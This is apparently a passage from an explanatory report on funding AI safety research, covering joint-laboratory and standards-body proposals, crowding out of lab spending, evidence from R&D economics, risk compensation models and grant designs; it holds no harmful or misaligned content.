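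Getting members to join would be difficult. Brundage thinks the main barrier is that nobody has produced a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. Open questions include who would take part, how they would make decisions and how they would sell what they built. The leading labs, which the project needs most, also have the least reason to join because they would give up more by merging than labs that are behind.

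The proposal addresses this objection by starting with deals that would benefit companies even if the merger never happened. Companies could, for example, share a data centre where a government provides power and physical security, while each keeps its own chips. This seems realistic, but the early steps might never lead to the later ones, because companies can accept cheaper security without agreeing to share their models.

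A joint project could also speed up the race it is supposed to calm. CFG's laboratory would add another frontier developer, and Petropoulos and colleagues want it to be able to advance the most powerful systems one day. Their colleagues reply that it should explore neglected approaches instead of copying American companies. But they also sized it to compete with those companies by 2026. If the laboratory stayed well behind, it probably wouldn't make the leaders go faster, but researchers would also learn less from its models about the most dangerous systems.

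A merger would reduce the number of competitors only if the leaders joined. If the companies in third, fourth and fifth place merged, they might become a stronger competitor. Countries outside the merger could also see it as an attempt to get ahead of them, and Brundage warns that too much secrecy would encourage that suspicion. The safety-only laboratory carries the least risk of this kind because it wouldn't build frontier models.

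### Rules before research

Some advocates of international regulation think a CERN for AI would solve the wrong problem. They argue that the main obstacles are weak enforcement and a lack of political will, and that more research won't make a careless company use the safeguards that already exist. They want governments to agree first on "red lines", things no developer may do. Governments would then set up an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. CERN has little relevant experience because, as Chatham House notes, it has focused on basic science and not on technical standards.

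This objection is strongest against a European catch-up laboratory, which would take tens of billions of euros and years of political attention without restraining anyone else. It also applies to the weakest-link part of the problem, getting every lab to use the methods.

Inspections may be even harder to arrange than a laboratory. Ho and colleagues observe that states find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring, and that such negotiations often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors would also need reliable tests for whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities, and developing those tests is a research problem. A safety-only laboratory could work on it while governments negotiated, so the two proposals compete for attention more than they conflict in principle.

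AI companies have been planning a much milder form of rule-making. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal supervision, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

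The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but it doesn't appear to have launched as of early December. The reports mention no shared research budget, and each company would presumably pay for its own compliance. The arrangement could stop members from undercutting one another on safety, but it wouldn't fund the discovery of new methods.

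The AI companies modelled their proposed body on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American brokers. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The companies' plan includes no government supervision, and they haven't said what the new body could do to a member that broke its rules.

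## The case that outside money replaces lab spending

A lab that wants some safety research has less reason to pay for it once somebody else does. If the lab then cuts its own safety budget, the donor has in effect paid for whatever the lab buys instead, which could be chips for its next model. This is called crowding out, and it can affect a £50,000 grant as easily as a joint laboratory costing billions.

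### A lab with a fixed target

Suppose a lab wants a total of G* spent on some line of research and doesn't care who pays. If outsiders supply P, the lab spends

max(0, G* − P)

In other words, it tops up the outside money until the total reaches G*, and it spends nothing if outsiders have already passed that point. With G* at $100 million and P at $30 million, the lab cuts its own spending to $70 million and the total stays at $100 million. Other starting points give very different results:

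| Lab's spending without outside money | Outside money | Lab's spending afterwards | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $30m | $70m | $100m | $0 |
| $100m | $130m | $0 | $130m | $30m |
| $10m | $30m | $0 | $30m | $20m |
| $0 | $30m | $0 | $30m | $30m |

Outside funding of $30 million can add $30 million of research or none, depending on how much the lab would have spent on its own. Donors can rarely find that out because labs don't publish their safety budgets.

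### What the theory predicts

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard theory of crowding out. It models people who each decide how much to give to a public good, and shows that moving a little wealth from one contributor to another leaves total giving unchanged, because the contributor who gained wealth increases their giving by exactly as much as the other reduces theirs.

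The same logic applies when a government taxes the contributors and spends the money on the public good. *Governmental Provision of Public Goods Need Not Crowd Out Private Provision* (Kondo and Glazer, 2016) illustrates this with a public television station. A thousand viewers each earn $50,000, pay $1,000 in tax and give the station $300. The government then raises each viewer's tax by $100 and passes the money to the station. If each viewer cuts their gift to $200, the station still receives $300,000 and each viewer still has $48,700 for everything else. The viewers were content with that split before the tax rose, so they go back to it.

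*Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of the theory, sets out the fairly strict conditions this exact offset needs. Everyone who pays the tax must already be a contributor, because a person who gives nothing has no gift to cut. The tax must not be so large that some contributors stop giving altogether. And people must care only about the total, not their own part in it.

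People often do care about their own contribution. Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* found that a tax in a laboratory experiment crowded out only some of the subjects' voluntary contributions, although the theory predicted that it would crowd out all of them. Kondo and Glazer cite an American estimate that each government dollar for charity displaced only 28 cents of private giving. An AI lab might behave similarly if its own safety team helps it recruit staff or reassure customers, since university research doesn't give it those benefits.

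Most outside money for AI safety comes from taxpayers and philanthropists, not from the labs, so the exact offset doesn't apply. But the model still predicts heavy crowding out wherever labs already contribute, because each contributor treats other people's spending on the public good like extra income. If only one lab contributes, and it would put 5 cents of each extra dollar into safety, $30 million of outside research raises the total by only $1.5 million, and the lab moves the other $28.5 million to other uses. With four identical labs, all contributing, the total rises by about $0.4 million, because the outside money is then like an extra $7.5 million for each lab, which makes each want only slightly more safety research.

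Outside money cannot replace lab spending on research that no lab would have funded. In the earlier example of the $100 million programme, a lab that paid alone would lose $60 million, so without an agreement each lab spends nothing. The worse the free-riding is on a topic, the less lab spending a donor can replace, so the crowding-out argument is weakest where the usual argument for outside funding is strongest.

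### Research that labs don't do, or that helps them do more

The fixed-target model also assumes that outside research and lab research are interchangeable. OpenAI disputes this in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which explains its $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project in February 2026. The company argues that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". Its examples are conceptual and theoretical work, and ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. OpenAI also wants outsiders to pursue research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working.

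OpenAI has an interest in this division of labour, which excuses it from funding the work it assigns to others, but the claim is plausible. A complexity theorist or an economist needs little compute and may prefer a university job. If OpenAI wouldn't have paid for such work, a grant for it falls in the bottom row of the table. There is less reason for optimism about grants for compute-heavy experiments, which OpenAI says it does itself.

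Outside research can also make a lab's own research more productive. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, describe a firm that ranks its possible research projects by expected return and funds them in that order until the next project would earn less than the cost of funding it. Public research can raise the returns on all the projects by supplying general principles, tools and trained people, so the firm funds more of them.

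For example, a lab might have little use for a large interpretability team until a university group finds a method that works on big models. In the fixed-target model, this discovery raises the target total, G*. If $30 million of outside work raises G* from $100 million to $140 million, the lab's spending rises from $100 million to $110 million, which is crowding in. If G* rises only to $120 million, the lab's spending falls to $90 million, but total spending is $20 million higher than before.

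### Evidence from other research

Economists have been measuring the effect of public research money on companies since the 1950s. David and colleagues collected 33 sets of results and found that public money replaced private money on balance in 11 of them. Those 11 included 9 of the 19 results for firms or smaller units, but only 2 of the 14 for whole industries or countries.

The industry results may overstate how much public funding increases private spending. A promising new technology attracts public and private money at the same time, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. David and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a simple count of findings. Most of the studies also concern public money paid directly to firms, whereas AI safety grants usually go to universities and nonprofits.

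Toole's work on the American drug industry, also covered in the review, is closer to the AI safety case because the public research was done outside the companies. Toole compared public and private spending in seven classes of medical technology over 15 years. A 1 percent larger stock of public basic research led to about 0.5 percent more private research, but only after six to eight years. Drug companies could patent products based on the public research, which gave them a reason to follow it up. Labs have a similar reason only where safety research improves their products, and a six-year lag would be far too long for AI.

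The best-known evidence for full crowding out comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which requires American federal agencies to reserve part of their research budgets for small firms. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten studied firms that applied for the programme's development grants between 1990 and 1992. Firms that do more research tend to win more grants, which would hide any crowding out, so Wallsten used differences in the agencies' budgets to isolate the effect of winning. Each grant of about $500,000 was accompanied by a fall of about $530,000 in the firm's own research spending.

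That looks like dollar-for-dollar replacement, but it rests on only 81 observations of listed firms, and the margin of error runs from under $100,000 to almost $1 million. Wallsten's explanation may apply to AI safety better than the estimate does. The programme told its managers to look for commercial promise, so they chose projects that investors would have liked anyway. AI safety funders face the same temptation, because the research that labs adopt fastest makes the best success story and may also be what the labs would have paid for themselves. The Virology Capabilities Test could be an example.

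*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found the opposite effect. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research. The study used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Because governments may favour industries that are already growing, it relied on changes in defence research, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's prospects.

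Those percentages apply to different bases. In an industry with $100 million of public research and $300 million of private research, an extra $10 million from the government would bring in $15 million to $18 million from companies. The effect would probably be smaller in AI safety, because a defence contractor that does more research may win a government order for the finished product, and nobody places a comparable order for alignment research. In the same study, public research in one country also raised private research in the same industry abroad, which is mildly encouraging for a British institute whose work is mostly useful to American labs.

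Newer reviews are more favourable to public funding than older ones. Most of the studies they cover find that subsidies stimulate private research, and the evidence on tax credits is more positive too. But the effect can vary a lot between firms. In one Spanish sample, public money fully replaced private research spending in about 30 percent of firms. A subsidy is also more likely to make a difference to a small company that can't borrow than to a frontier lab that can raise billions from investors.

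### Competition for researchers

Even if labs keep their safety budgets the same, outside money can make those budgets buy less. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in American wage data that government research spending raised scientists' pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics, so the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies that received no public money also had to pay more, so they could afford less research.

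Of this evidence, Goolsbee's seems to apply best to AI safety research, because so few people can lead it. Suppose 100 of them earn $500,000 each, or $50 million in total. A donor adds $10 million, but nobody else is yet qualified. Competition could then push salaries up to $600,000, raising spending by 20 percent while the same 100 people do the same amount of work. Ho and colleagues worry about a version of this problem, in which a joint laboratory draws safety researchers away from labs.

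The effect should weaken as more people enter the field. Grants that train newcomers, or bring in mathematicians and economists who weren't working on AI, increase the supply of researchers. A researcher who leaves a lab for an outside grant may also do more safety research than before, if the lab had them working mostly on its products. Chip prices are less of a concern, because safety research uses too small a share of the world's AI chips to affect them much.

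### Looking for the effect in AI labs

None of these studies covers an AI lab. A direct test would need each lab's safety spending by topic, before and after a large outside grant, and outsiders don't have that data. Even with those figures, it would be hard to separate the grant's effect from the effects of other changes at the lab that year.

Wallsten suggests a more practical test: following the proposals that almost won funding. The Alignment Project shortlisted and then rejected 41 proposals. If labs or other funders later paid for many of them, the 60 winners might have found money elsewhere too. If most of the 41 never went ahead, the grants were probably necessary. The sample is small and the rejected proposals were presumably somewhat weaker than the winners, but the UK's AI Security Institute already has the list.

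News about one lab's teams and grants is much weaker evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a programme for outside safety researchers on April 6, 2026, hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. OpenAI had closed those teams in May and October 2024. It also disbanded a later team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, the same month as its gift to the Alignment Project.

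The dates don't show that one event caused another. OpenAI broke up the first two teams well over a year before it announced the fellowship, and closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce spending, because its members may continue their work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI also funds the fellowship itself, so this can't be a case of outside money replacing lab money. At most, OpenAI could be replacing work by its own staff with cheaper work by outsiders. Fellows receive a stipend, mentoring and credits for using OpenAI's models but can't enter its internal systems, so they would be poor substitutes for staff in research that needs close access to models.

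### When safety research leads to more risk

Outside money can fail to make AI safer even if labs don't cut their safety spending. When something becomes safer, people may use it more dangerously, as drivers may go faster in a car with better brakes. Economists call this risk compensation. Unlike crowding out, which reduces the amount of safety research, it reduces the benefit of the research that gets done.

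In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled how competing AI developers respond to safety breakthroughs. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model. Each company chooses between safety and performance. A safety breakthrough lets it build either an equally capable system at lower risk or a more capable system at the old level of risk. Since a more capable system may help it beat its rivals, the company gives up some of the extra safety for performance, and competition can lead it to give up all of it.

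*Notes on risk compensation* shows that this can happen even with a single lab. Let S be the amount of safety work that outsiders have done and C the capability of the system the lab deploys. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab chooses C to maximise

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

where k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, provided S is larger than k. If k is 1 and S is 2, the lab chooses a C of 1 and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If outsiders double S to 4, the lab raises C to 3 and the chance falls to 47 percent. The extra safety work has made catastrophe more likely, because it persuaded the lab to deploy something much stronger.

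The result depends on the lab being able to raise C as far as it likes. If a regulation or a technical limit holds C at 1, doubling the safety work raises the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent. In the model by Trager and colleagues, safety gains persist when companies are already close to the highest performance they can achieve, and very large improvements can persist because they bring companies to that limit. This means that a small safety improvement may help most when companies are reckless, since they have no caution left to give up.

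One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI companies were not holding back much, so safety research could not make them much less cautious. The post's author largely agreed, but thought this could well change as systems became more dangerous. The commenter added that much technical safety work also helps people agree on how large the risks are, which could make the least worried company more careful. That seems right for tests of dangerous abilities, but less clearly right for a technique that makes a strong model easier to control and thus easier to justify releasing.

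### Designs that limit crowding out

A donor could require labs to match its money. Unlike an unconditional grant, matching lowers the price of research for the lab. If the donor adds a dollar for each dollar the lab spends, the lab gets $2 of research for $1 and has a reason to buy more. Faias and colleagues cite work showing that small matching grants make everyone better off when all the parties already contribute.

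But a simple match wouldn't increase research at a lab with a fixed target. A lab that wanted $100 million of research would spend $50 million and let the donor pay the rest. To prevent this, the donor would have to match only spending above the lab's previous level, which would require reliable accounts. A lab could still relabel ordinary product work as safety research, or hold back spending until the match began. David and colleagues point out a similar weakness in tax credits, which also lower the price of research but leave companies free to favour projects that pay off quickly.

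Governments could instead charge labs a levy and give the money to an independent fund. A 1 percent levy on OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion would raise about $500 million a year. A levy would also collect money from labs that contribute nothing voluntarily, which a fund like the AI Safety Fund can't do.

However, a levy on labs that already pay for safety research closely resembles the tax on television viewers. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on this research and must now pay a $30 million levy that funds the same work. It can cut its own budget to $70 million, leaving both its costs and the total unchanged. A $150 million levy would raise the total by $50 million, because the lab can't cut its budget below zero. To raise total spending, a levy therefore needs to be larger than what the labs already spend, or to fund work they wouldn't do. Requiring labs to maintain their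 own spending would also help, but it has the same accounting problems as matching.

Another option is to subsidise the more careful labs, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that this doesn't reliably improve safety when those labs are only slightly more careful than their rivals.

Funding only topics that labs neglect is the easiest of these designs to start, since it requires no new law or access to company accounts. Grantmakers can look at what labs publish and whom they hire, and ask former employees what their managers refused to fund. They will make mistakes, because labs keep some work secret and may have good reasons for ignoring a topic. A lab may also drop a topic after seeing outsiders fund it, so grantmakers would need to recheck periodically.

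Trying to avoid crowding out lab spending can also make risk compensation worse. *Notes on risk compensation* observes that labs are already working on the safety of systems they are about to release, so outside research on much stronger future systems is less likely to duplicate theirs. But that research may make a lab willing to release a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Tests that reveal danger are less likely to have this effect, and labs have less reason to fund them because the results might delay their products.
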